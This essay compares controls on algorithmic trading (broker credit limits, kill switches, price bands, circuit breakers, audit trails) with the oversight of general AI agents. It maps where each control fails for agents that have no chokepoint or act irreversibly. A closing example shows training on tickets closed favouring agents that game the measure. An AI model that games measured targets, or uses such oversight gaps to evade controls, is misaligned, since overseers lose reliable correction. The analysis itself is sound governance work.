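# Does the oversight of algorithmic trading carry over to general AI agents?

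## Trading without review of each order, and why it is offered as a model for AI agents

In algorithmic trading, software decides whether and when to send orders to a market, and at what price and size. It accounts for most trading on large stock exchanges. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons with a chapter on the stock market, writes that algorithms execute roughly three-quarters of US stock trades. These orders take effect without a person reviewing each one first, and regulators allow this.

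People who build and govern AI agents have taken an interest in this arrangement. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, running code, browsing the web or making payments. Having a person approve each action is slow and expensive, and removes much of the reason for using an agent. Stock markets look like evidence that a society can do without such approval, even where mistakes cost millions. The strength of that evidence depends on why the arrangement works in trading, which is an unusual activity in several ways.

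### One purchase of shares

Suppose an investor wants to buy 100 shares in a company for no more than $50 each. Her instruction, called an order, names the share, the quantity, the side (buy or sell) and usually a price limit. Stock exchanges take orders only from their member firms, so she enters hers in the app of a broker, a firm licensed to trade for customers. The broker's software checks that her account holds the $5,000 and forwards the order.

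An exchange is a marketplace with a rule for matching buyers and sellers, and today the marketplace is a computer. It keeps a list of the unfilled orders in each share, in order of price and then of arrival. If the best offer on the list is 100 shares at $49.98, the computer pairs it with her order and there is a trade at $49.98, a fraction of a second after she pressed the button. (US brokers send many small investors' orders to wholesale dealers instead of to an exchange. Those dealers hold licences too.)

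She has now agreed to buy the shares but does not yet own them. A clearing house becomes the seller to her broker and the buyer from the other broker, so if one broker fails overnight, the other still gets its shares or its money. For US shares, this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation. The clearing house also nets the day's trades, so a broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares and sold 9,000 has only 1,000 to collect. The last step is settlement, when money and securities are exchanged. Since May 2024, US rules have set this at one business day after the trade.

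Nobody handled the order after the investor pressed the button, but she made the decision herself. In algorithmic trading, software takes over much of that decision too.

### How people stopped seeing each order

In the early 1970s, the same purchase went through several people. The investor telephoned her broker, who wrote out a ticket. A clerk passed it to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, where a floor broker took it to the specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping an orderly market in that share, and the two agreed on a price aloud. Any of these people might question an order for 100,000 shares from a customer who usually bought 100. This checking was incidental to their work of handling orders, and it ended when people no longer handled each order.

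Trading moved from people to computers in stages. In 1976 the New York exchange began sending small orders to the specialist electronically, bypassing the floor broker. Toronto's exchange began matching orders by computer the following year, and by the 1990s US firms were running electronic markets with no trading floor. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, adopted rules against trading at a worse price than one available on another market. The rules protected only prices that a computer could reach immediately, which excluded those handled by people on a floor.

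Trading firms then competed to be faster. Scharre points out that a blink lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, while high-frequency traders, the fastest of the algorithmic firms, work in millionths of a second. They rent space for their servers inside the exchange's server rooms, and some pay extra to move the machines a few feet closer. At this speed, per-decision review, in which a person looks at each action before it takes effect, is physically impossible.

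Still, "no review" covers two different arrangements. The simplest trading programs split a large order into small ones, so that a big sale does not push the price down sharply. A person has decided to sell, and the software only chooses when to place each order. Other programs also decide what to trade. Some buy a share when its price falls well below its recent average, on the assumption that the price will recover. Others look for a share that costs less on one market than on another. No person decides on each of these trades, but someone chose the strategy, and developers will have run it against real market data with trading switched off.

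People are still involved in this kind of trading. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by meelod that draws a lesson for AI agents from a trading failure, places the human work before and around execution: setting limits, approving strategies, responding to alerts, and changing the system after something goes wrong. An AI agent that carries out a person's decision in many small steps resembles a program that splits up an order. An agent with a general goal and a budget is closer to a program that decides what to trade, and the comparison needs more evidence in that case.

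### A trading program and a general AI agent

A general AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools such as email, code, browsers and payments to pursue open-ended tasks. The program that buys below the average price is not a general AI agent, because it can only read prices and send, change or cancel orders.

*I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a CNA commentary from April 2026, describes a good example of the other kind. The writer, a hydrologist in Calgary, had never traded anything. The writer described the system in plain language to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed and directed its work as it wrote the code. Within a week, they had built a platform of 50 modules that reads the news, estimates probabilities, sizes its bets and trades on prediction markets (markets in contracts that pay out if some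 event happens) around the clock, without supervision.

The agent in that story is general, since it could also have written a model of snowmelt. The platform it produced contains a language model too, but it is a trading program because all it can do, apart from reading, is trade. Whether a system contains a language model therefore matters much less than what it can do to the world.

In the interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes agency as a matter of degree that varies in three ways. The first is how far a system works out its own steps from a general goal, the second is how far it can act outside the chat window, and the third is how long it keeps running after the person who started it has stopped attending to it. The simple trading program ranks fairly high on the third and near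 zero on the first.

General AI agents are also starting to trade. Robinhood, a US retail broker, lets a customer's AI agent trade in a separate account that holds only the money the customer puts there, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The customer is responsible for what the agent buys. Brokers had been connecting agents to their platforms for only about six months when Finance Magnates described the practice in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

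### Five features of trading

Five features of stock trading might explain why it can do without per-decision review.

Trading has a single measurable objective. A firm judges a program by its trading profit and loss, which it can check throughout the day.

A trading program has a narrow action space, which is the set of things a system can do. It can mainly send, change or cancel orders.

A chokepoint is a place that every action must pass through and where a machine or a person can check or stop it. Orders pass through chokepoints such as the exchange and the broker's gateway, the computer that sends its customers' orders to the market.

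Settlement, the final exchange, follows the trade within a day or two, so a firm quickly learns what it has bought and must soon pay for it.

A licensed firm is also legally liable for every order sent through it, and it can lose its licence.

A general AI agent may have some of these and lack others. For example, a purchasing agent that can pay only with one company card has a chokepoint for its payments, but the card doesn't limit what the agent emails to suppliers.

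### What the comparison has to establish

The argument from trading has three premises: stock markets gave up reviewing each decision, the results have been tolerable, and AI agents resemble trading programs in whatever made the results tolerable. Its conclusion is that people can also give up reviewing each decision an AI agent makes.

The second step is open to dispute, since automated markets have had some spectacular failures. But most of the difficulty is in the third step, because researchers must identify "whatever made the results tolerable" before they can look for it in an AI agent. That means asking what replaced per-decision review in trading, and whether the replacement needed the five features.

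Whether the oversight of algorithmic trading carries over to AI agents depends on what replaced the people on the trading floor. If it was mainly automatic checks that reject orders above a certain size, those checks need a point that every action must pass through and a range of actions narrow enough for "size" to be meaningful, but they would also work on a program with no single measurable objective. If it was mainly the fear of losing a licence, the most important condition is a licensed firm that can be held liable, and a legislature could in principle create such a role for AI agents. It is also possible that nothing fully replaced those people and that markets absorb the losses, which would be a poor precedent for an agent whose mistakes harm strangers.

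### A warning and a source of tools

Zittrain uses trading as a warning. He starts from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in under an hour, and is struck that it happened "within even a limited domain". The trading programs followed fairly simple rules, but each was built on the assumption that the others would not change, and together they produced trades that none of their makers had foreseen.

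His second example is of two Amazon booksellers who let software set the price of the same biology book. According to Scharre, who also tells the story, one seller reset its price once a day to 0.9983 times the other's, and a few hours later the other reset its own to 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, doubling them roughly every three days. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed. Undercutting a rival slightly is sensible, and the other rule probably was too, if that seller did not own a copy and meant to buy one from the rival after making a sale. The two rules drove the prices up only in combination, and a person checking either seller's price change on an early day would likely have approved it. The case therefore counts against relying on review of each decision as well as against doing without it.

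Zittrain says that machines should ask the user for confirmation rather than act in the world unattended, but he concedes that users click through permission requests without reading them. He mostly proposes other remedies. Agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a human financial adviser might. They could take only a limited number of steps before a person had to restart them, just as internet routers discard a packet of data after a set number of hops. Labels would mark messages as coming from an agent and make them traceable to whoever is responsible, and those who used the labels would have their liability capped. The labels would serve roughly the same purpose as a stock market's record of who sent each order.

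Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, wrote a post called *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*. It maps the controls on high-frequency trading to "deterministic guardrails" and automated risk management for agents, according to o16g's *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a digest for software engineers. A deterministic guardrail is a fixed rule outside the model that always gives the same result for the same input. Such rules are attractive because they can be applied without understanding the strategy behind an order, for example by rejecting any order above 10,000 shares. The digest recommends that engineers borrow real-time limits, kill switches (means of stopping a system at once) and audit trails.

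Despite recommending much the same tools, meelod doubts that such rules can be as simple for agents. A position limit, which caps how much of a stock a firm may hold, has a clear meaning. For an agent, the equivalent might be a limit on spending, messages to outsiders, access to private data or irreversible actions, depending on the job. Trading programs are also easier to review afterwards, because one can check what the program bought, how much and at what price, while an agent can use each tool correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent's behaviour may also change when its supplier updates the model or someone adds a tool, so an approval given in March may be a poor guide to how the system behaves in June.

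The essay's most awkward example for the comparison is harm that has no price, such as a biased hiring screen, which can do damage for years without any number moving sharply enough to set off an alarm. meelod responds by taking from finance a list of questions to ask about an agent (what can it do, where are the hard limits, who is responsible for them) and letting the answers differ by system. That seems right, but if the limits have to be worked out afresh for each use, the record of stock markets cannot show in advance that they will hold.

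### Who can stop the game

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, came to trading with a different worry, a "flash war" in which automated forces escalate without anyone choosing it. He wanted to know what happens when opposing armies hand decisions to machines that react faster than people can, and the stock market was the one place where something similar had already happened.

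He objects to taking comfort from markets because somebody can halt a market. Regulators installed circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move beyond a set limit, whereas "battlefields lack these fail-safes", as he wrote in a CNAS article (2018). He repeated in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody can call a timeout in war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same crash and considers the circuit breakers on individual shares a promising approach for military AI. The two positions are partly compatible, because an army can build a pause into its own systems. But it cannot make the enemy's systems pause, whereas an exchange can halt trading for everyone on it.

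Scharre's argument is about the chokepoint and who has authority there, and it applies only partly to general AI agents. A company that runs an agent can switch it off, and so can the model's supplier if the agent depends on the supplier's servers. But when agents from several companies start to trigger one another's actions across email, web shops and payment systems, as the two booksellers' programs did within a single shop, it is much less clear who could stop them all.

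Scharre also argues that an autonomous weapon should be judged by how much damage it could do when it fails, as it eventually will, and whether people can accept that damage. He rejects the usual defence of automation, that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. By the same test, the case for automated trading depends on what limits the damage when an algorithm fails.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, is one of the people who would have to write the rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June 2026, she said that trading firms for now use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). If many agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could make a market panic worse. She wants to know whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain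 what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

She then said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", which is a reason to doubt that the rules for today's trading programs will cover agents. She also said that the obvious fallback, relying on a person to check every agent action, is "unlikely to be realistic". She sees a need for "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" instead, but this is not yet a plan.

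Her open questions are more concrete and concern shopping and payments more than trading. She asks how a customer can securely consent to an agent making many purchases, and who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing or a fraudster tricks it. Stock markets have long-standing answers to both questions, since the broker holds the customer's authority and is responsible for the order. The questions remain open for an agent told to refill the fridge, even though that job is fairly narrow.

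## What each trading control depends on

An order for shares passes through a series of automatic controls, some at the broker, some at the exchange and some after the trade. Rulebooks specify what each control measures, where it acts and who is responsible for it, well enough to check whether each would still work in a market that lacked one of the five features. They are poor evidence of how well the controls perform, because a firm can follow a rule badly or break it.

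### At the broker

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Until then, some brokers had let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The rule covers every broker that can trade directly on a US exchange, whether it trades for itself or gives customers access.

The SEC required pre-trade controls, automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange, largely because trading programs act so quickly. Its *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the release that explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff need two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Only a control that acts before an order leaves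 the broker can prevent this.

The most basic trading control is a credit limit. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer over a preset credit threshold. Suppose a broker allows a fund $1 million, and the fund's program sends an order for 100,000 shares at $40. The order is worth $4 million, so the broker's software rejects it before it reaches an exchange. If the program instead splits the purchase into 40 orders of 2,500 shares, worth $100,000 each, the first ten pass and the eleventh is rejected, because the limit applies to the customer's combined orders.

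The limit counts orders when the program sends them, not when they trade. The SEC rejected one firm's request to count only completed trades, because a fast program can run up huge obligations before anyone adds up its trades. For strategies whose orders mostly go unfilled, however, the SEC lets a broker count an open order at less than its full value if the broker has a reasonable model of how likely the order is to trade and keeps checking that model. A program that usually cancels nine orders in ten might then have several million dollars of orders open under a $1 million limit, and how well the limit works would depend on how accurate the model is.

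A credit limit misses some errors. The SEC gives the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit limit treats them the same. A check that compares the order's price with the current market price rejects the second one. The rule requires checks on price and size, and also a check for duplicate orders. Several firms objected that a program may send two identical orders on purpose. The SEC replied that brokers should take the customer's usual trading pattern into account, so even a simple check for duplicates depends on some knowledge of the customer.

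The rule contains no dollar figures. The SEC thought that no single model would suit every firm, and it expects brokers to choose the thresholds after looking into each customer's business, finances and trading. People therefore judge each customer in advance, and the software applies that judgement to every order. If the judgement is bad, the software can work correctly and still protect nobody, as when a broker gives a small fund a limit of $1 billion. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a digest of findings by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds.

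The broker must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot run them itself and simply assure the broker that its orders pass. The broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract and after a thorough review, but it remains responsible for them. The broker must review the whole system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. That certificate is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page for brokers. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly change algorithmic strategies to register with it.

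Of the five features, a chokepoint is essential to the broker's check, because a customer with another route to the exchange could avoid it. The broker can enforce the $1 million limit even if the program has no single measurable objective, since the broker doesn't need to know what the program is meant to achieve or whether that aim is sensible.

The credit limit also depends heavily on the narrow action space. An order is a number of shares at a price, so software can multiply the two and add up the results. If a program could also sign leases and write to journalists, the broker would need a common unit to measure those actions alongside trades. A credit limit would still catch the program's overspending, but it wouldn't catch a letter to a journalist.

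The check depends less directly on having a liable, licensed firm. The software would reject the same orders without one, but whoever set the threshold would have less reason to set it well. The exclusive control requirement gives control of the check to the party that is liable if it fails. The customer would be a worse choice because it gains from speed.

### In the trading firm

European rules apply earlier in the chain, to the firm that builds and runs the program. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept it in its own law after leaving the EU.

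The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, publishes a version of RTS 6 that requires a firm to have clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must then introduce the algorithm under preset limits, for example on how many shares it trades and on how many exchanges. The European Commission also requires stress tests and a yearly self-assessment and validation, in which the firm examines its own systems and controls.

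Testing works fairly well on a program that can only send, change and cancel orders. The firm can feed it recorded prices, block its orders and see what it would have done. The test leaves out how other traders would have responded, which is a real gap, but it covers most kinds of action the program can take. A test of an agent with a browser and an email account covers a much smaller share of what the agent might do. A pass is also harder to define when the agent has no single measurable objective. The duty to retest after a substantial update is awkward too, since the company running an agent may not control when its supplier changes the model, as meelod pointed out.

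Once the program is running, RTS 6 requires the firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. For this to help, the European Commission says, the firm should always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, the only safe choice in an emergency is to cancel every order.

A kill switch can do more in trading than elsewhere because it can cancel unfilled orders as well as stop new ones. An unfilled order is an offer, which the firm can withdraw until somebody accepts it. The switch cannot undo completed trades, and most of what a general AI agent does is more like a completed trade than an open order. Once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file, there is no pending action to cancel. Its operator can still usefully stop the next action, but would have to build in a delay before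 actions take effect to be able to cancel them.

RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring that alerts staff within five seconds of an event. The firm must test its contact procedures so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A companion regulation for exchanges sets the same five-second limit, on the grounds that a slower alert would not be effective.

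In the five seconds before an alert appeared, the faulty program in the SEC's calculation would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million. Alerts therefore cannot replace pre-trade controls, and the European Commission treats them as separate layers. Pre-trade controls stop bad orders, alerts pick up signs of disorderly trading, and post-trade controls monitor the firm's market and credit risks. All three need people to decide what counts as abnormal. This is manageable for orders, because a program that normally sends ten a second and suddenly sends a thousand has plainly gone wrong. It is harder for general agents, because one that writes ten times as many emails as it did yesterday may just have more work to do.

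### On the exchange

US exchanges limit how fast an individual stock's price can move, under a joint plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. For each stock, the plan sets a reference price, roughly the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and a band around it. No exchange may carry out a trade outside the band. For most of the day, the band for a large company's stock is 5% on either side, so if the reference price is $40, the stock can trade only between $38 and $42.

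The fund's program now sends a smaller order to buy 20,000 shares at up to $42. The order can cost at most $840,000, so it passes the $1 million limit. Suppose it also passes the broker's price check, which accepts prices up to 5% from the market. Sellers are offering only 15,000 shares at $42 or less. The program buys all of them within a fraction of a second, at an average of $41, and the remaining 5,000 shares of its order become a bid at $42.

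The best bid in the market is now at the upper edge of the band, and nobody is selling at a price the band allows. This starts what the plan calls a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds and during which trading can continue, but not above $42. The limit state ends if sellers fill the whole bid or the fund cancels it, perhaps with its kill switch. If neither happens within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and trading in that share stops on every US exchange. The listing exchange then collects buy and sell orders and reopens trading with an auction at a single price.

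Fifteen seconds is enough time for other programs to respond, and five minutes is enough for people. A trader at the fund can ask why the program was buying so aggressively. Other investors can look for news about the company and decide whether to sell at $42. This is a kind of human review, but people review the overall situation, and only when the price has moved unusually fast.

A price band catches sudden errors and panics but not slower mistakes, because its reference price follows the market and the band moves with it. A share that climbed steadily by 4% every five minutes could rise by about 60% in an hour without reaching the edge of the band.

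The market-wide circuit breaker depends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, although neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

These halts need a price that means the same thing to everybody, which a narrow action space makes possible. They also need every exchange to stop together. If one carried on, sellers would go there and the price would keep falling. The chokepoint is therefore a group of exchanges bound by a common rule rather than one machine. The halts do not depend on who sent the orders. An exchange can refuse a trade at $43 whether the buyer is a pension fund, a licensed dealer or a program whose owner nobody can find. Of all the controls, this one depends least on having a liable,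 licensed firm behind each order, though someone must still have authority over the exchanges.

When a bad trade gets through anyway, the exchange can cancel it as a last resort if the price was clearly erroneous. A member firm usually has 30 minutes to ask for this. Price bands have replaced cancellation in many cases, because trades inside the band generally stand. The fund in the example bought too quickly and paid an average of $41 for shares that had just cost $40. It lost about $15,000 and will not get the money back.

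Exchanges have good reason to be strict about cancelling trades. The seller of those 15,000 shares may already have used the proceeds to buy something else, so a cancellation can leave an innocent person with a position he did not want. The exchange can shift a loss from one party to another in this way only because both brokers have agreed to its rules, and it can do so fairly only if there is a recent market price to compare with the mistaken one.

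### Fast measurement and legal finality

The clearing house, which bears the risk that a broker will fail before settlement, protects itself by collecting margin, a deposit against possible losses.

Suppose the fund's broker owes $615,000 for the 15,000 shares and collapses overnight. The clearing house must still pay the seller's broker. It receives the shares, but the price has fallen to $38 by the time it sells them, so it gets $570,000 and is $45,000 short. It covers the gap with the margin the failed broker had deposited. The clearing house sets each broker's margin by estimating how far the price of the broker's unsettled trades might move before it could sell them, and it recalculates the amount as prices change. A broker whose customers take bigger risks therefore has to put up more money straight away.

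Margin exposes an ambiguity in the term "rapid settlement", which covers two things that happen to go together in stock markets. The first is fast measurement, because anyone can value a position immediately by multiplying the number of shares by the current price. The second is legal finality, the moment when money and shares change hands for good. US shares reach finality one business day after the trade, but people can measure the gain or loss on them within a second.

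Nearly all the controls depend on fast measurement. The price check compares an order with the current price, and the price band follows the average price over the last five minutes. The clearing house could not set margin if it learned a position's value a month late.

Fast finality matters much less, and the history of the settlement rule gives some direct evidence of this. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, which includes the market access rule, allowed three business days for settlement. The SEC has since cut that to two and then to one. The pre-trade controls worked the same way throughout because they act before there is anything to settle.

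A delay before trades become final makes them easier to cancel. If the exchange cancels a trade half an hour after it happened, no shares or money have changed hands yet, so the clearing house drops the trade from the next day's list. If both had moved at the instant of the trade, as they can in some crypto markets, the exchange would have to recover them from somebody who might no longer have them. But the clearing house needs margin, a deposit that insures against a party failing before its trades settle, only because of this delay. A longer delay leaves more unsettled trades to cover and so requires a larger deposit. The right length is a compromise between being able to undo mistakes and keeping deposits small.

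General AI agents often have the opposite combination, in which actions are final immediately but errors take a long time to find. An email to a customer is final when the agent sends it, and the company may not discover for months that the email contained a promise the agent shouldn't have made. Making such actions final sooner would not help. The agent's operator would want an outbox that holds messages for an hour, which is easy to build, and a way to notice a bad message within that hour, which is harder.

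Even in trading, a firm can quickly measure whether it is losing money, but not whether its program is sound. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research up to August 2026, defines a program's net return as the change in value of its holdings minus fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, the program's own effect on the price, the cost of delay, the cost of borrowing and any charges particular to the market. The change in value is visible immediately, but judging the strategy takes much longer because a lucky program and a skilful one can show the same profit for a long time. In the public research that Zhu and Cai examined, no general AI method had been shown to earn lasting returns after costs and risk.

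### Manipulation and the audit trail

A check on a single order can measure its size and price exactly, but it is of little use when each order is harmless and the harm comes from the pattern of orders.

Suppose a program wants to buy 5,000 shares, and sellers are asking $40. It enters ten orders to sell 1,000 shares each, at prices a few cents higher, and plans to cancel them before they are filled. Other traders see the sell orders, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers to $39.95. The program buys its 5,000 shares at that price, saving $250, and cancels the sell orders. Traders call this spoofing, and US law forbids it. Yet every order has a normal size and a sensible price, and the buy and sell orders together come to about $600,000, well within the credit limit. The sell orders are illegal because the program plans to cancel them, and no field in an order records that plan.

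Cancelling orders is not suspicious in itself. The SEC acknowledged in its release that some active strategies complete only a small percentage of their orders, so it let brokers count open orders at a discount. A legitimate program using such a strategy can look much like a spoofing program for a while.

More exact checks on each order would not solve this. In *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), Rashie proposes letting an AI trading agent's order through only if a proof checker can show mathematically that the order obeys the firm's written rules. For instance, a compliance officer writes that no trade may exceed 10% of the capital available that day. An AI model translates this rule into formal code in advance, and the checker tests every order against that code. The self-published proposal relies on speed figures from Amazon's access-control software, not on tests in a market. The method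 could well work for a rule about capital, but so would an ordinary comparison of two numbers. Proving that each order obeys the size rule also doesn't explain why the program sent ten of them.

Rashie also argues that a filter which is right 99.9% of the time cannot meet the standard of "exclusive control". This seems to misread the phrase, which concerns who controls the check. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not infallible. A firm that used a language model to check orders would have to defend that design as reasonable, which might be hard for other reasons.

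Regulators deal with manipulation mostly after the trade. The SEC's rule requires that a broker's surveillance staff get reports of completed trades immediately, but it lets them look for fraud and manipulation later, as the circumstances require. RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, and to report suspicious orders to the authorities. Both approaches have the weakness that a broker sees only its own customers' orders. A manipulator can place the false sell orders through one broker and buy through another, and neither will see anything odd. (Some harmful patterns need no manipulator. Learning programs can end up keeping prices high together without any message between them.)

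Seeing the whole pattern requires combining the records of every broker and exchange. The United States does this with the Consolidated Audit Trail. An audit trail is a record that lets an investigator trace an action to the firm and customer responsible, and this is the largest example. It was created in response to the Flash Crash. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, recalled that regulators had no combined order data available that day. Some exchanges and self-regulatory bodies kept their own trails, but these differed in format, scope and accuracy. The SEC proposed a common record three weeks after the crash, adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the industry's plan for it in 2016.

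Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's life, such as its arrival, its transfer to another market, a change, a cancellation or a trade, and the system links these reports into one history. Their clocks have to agree closely, because an investigator needs to know whether the program cancelled its sell orders just before or just after it bought. The SEC has used the data to prosecute an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of somebody else's order), according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The trail does not stop trades as they happen. Firms have three days after a trade to correct errors in their reports, and FINRA's findings for 2026 include firms that missed that deadline.

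The audit trail is also expensive, and the industry has fought for years over who should pay for it. Costs have grown well beyond the 2016 estimate, partly because trading volumes rose more than expected, according to an April fact sheet from the SEC (2026). In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of recording each trade three ways between the exchange and the two brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost cuts, including deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

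On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system. It now belongs jointly to 29 exchanges and associations, which the SEC says has made it difficult to run. Under the proposal, they and the brokers would send much the same data directly to the SEC or its contractor. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that Congress would fund the system but that the SEC would recover the money through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said running costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before savings of more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and existing reporting duties remain in force in the meantime.

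Critics on the right wanted to abolish the trail because they saw it as an invasion of investors' privacy. They got part of what they wanted, since firms no longer report personally identifiable information to it. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to ask the broker who the customer is. The trail therefore depends even more on the licensed firm, which is liable and has to know its customer, keep the records and answer the investigator.

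An audit trail for general AI agents would lack much of what the trading audit trail depends on. Trading orders come in a few standard types, so a computer can link the records of thousands of firms. Records of what agents did in email, web shops and code would be far more varied. Companies with no duty to share them would hold many of these records, and some actions would leave no record outside the agent's own log.

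### The controls against the five features

For each control, the table gives a judgement on what would happen if the market lost one feature and kept the other four. "Works" means the control would still do its main job.

| Control | Without a single measurable objective | Without a narrow action space | Without a chokepoint | Without rapid settlement | Without a liable licensed firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
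| Credit limit | Works | Weaker: covers only actions with a price | Fails: orders go round it | Works, given current prices | Weaker: nobody has to set it sensibly |
| Price and size checks | Works | Fails for actions with no normal price or size | Fails: orders go round them | Works, given current prices | Weaker: nobody has to set them sensibly |
| Testing before use | Weaker: harder to define a pass | Weaker: tests cover less of what the system can do | Works | Works, but late results make tests slow | Weaker: nobody has to test |
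| Kill switch | Works | Weaker: many actions leave nothing to cancel | Weaker: stops the program but not its open orders | Works | Weaker: nobody has to use it |
| Real-time alerts | Works | Weaker: harder to define "abnormal" | Weaker: staff miss some actions | Weaker if losses show up late | Weaker: nobody has to respond |
| Yearly certification and self-assessment | Works | Weaker: more to assess | Weaker: unchecked routes escape the review | Works | Fails: nobody to certify or to punish |
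| Price bands and circuit breakers | Works | Fails: no common price | Fails: trading moves elsewhere | Works, given current prices | Works |
| Trade cancellation | Works | Fails for actions that nobody can reverse | Fails: nobody has authority over both sides | Needs fast measurement; a delay in finality helps | Weaker: the losing side may refuse |
| Clearing-house margin | Works | Fails for obligations with no price | Fails: some trades escape it | Needs fast measurement; a delay in finality makes it dearer | Fails: nobody reliable to collect from |
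| Audit trail | Works | Weaker: records are hard to link | Weaker: records have gaps | Works | Fails: leads to an account nobody answers for |

As the column on the single measurable objective shows, almost none of these controls uses the program's goal. This is surprising because the clear goal of profit seems to make trading safe to automate, while vague goals seem to make AI agents harder to oversee. Margin does require losses to be measurable in money, but a program can lose a measurable amount of money whatever its purpose. For example, a spending limit will stop a purchasing agent from overspending even if its job is to keep an office pleasant. Profit and loss matters more inside the trading firm, which uses it to decide whether to continue a strategy.

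Most of the outright failures occur because there is no chokepoint or no narrow action space. Without a chokepoint, actions don't pass through the control, however well designed it is. When the action space is too broad, actions reach the control but there is nothing sensible to measure. A company can fix the first problem for its own agent by sending everything through one gateway. A limit at that gateway would work well for a $900 purchase order but not for a letter to a supplier.

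The columns depend on each other. Orders pass through a broker because exchanges admit only their members, and brokers keep out unchecked orders because they could lose their licence for letting them in. If the liable licensed firm disappeared, the chokepoint might not last long either, because customers who want speed would look for a broker willing to drop the checks. Some brokers were dropping them before 2010, even though they could lose their licence, until the SEC made the checks compulsory.

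## What economic and legal theory says about the five features

Most of the theory behind the five features is older than algorithmic trading. Economists and lawyers developed it for cases involving teachers, accountants and factory owners, to explain when one party can delegate a task to another without watching every step. It gives a reason why each feature would make oversight easier, but that reason is usually too narrow to fully support the argument from trading.

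### Profit as a score

Economists call someone who wants a job done the principal and whoever does it, usually a person, the agent. The principal can't watch the agent all day, so the textbook remedy is to pay for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs that have several parts when the results show only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

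Suppose a support worker has two tasks: closing customers' tickets, and looking for the faults that keep producing them. Her employer can count the tickets she closes, but nobody can measure her work on faults. Each task is worth little without the other, so let the value of a day's work be $10 times the hours she spends on tickets times the hours she spends on faults. On a fixed wage, she is happy to work eight hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her employer asks for four hours on each task, and the day's work is worth $160. Then the employer adds a bonus for every ticket closed. Time spent on faults earns her no bonus, so she stops looking for them and works ten hours, all on tickets. The day's work is now worth $10 × 10 × 0 = $0.

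Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for contracts that pay a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to measured results. If the job is worthless without its unmeasured part, and the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, the best such contract is a fixed wage alone.

A trading firm is in an easier position because profit measures nearly everything it wants from a program. An AI agent that handles support tickets is in the worker's position. Software doesn't want money, but a developer who trains it on the number of tickets closed will favour versions that close more tickets, even if they don't solve the customers' problems.

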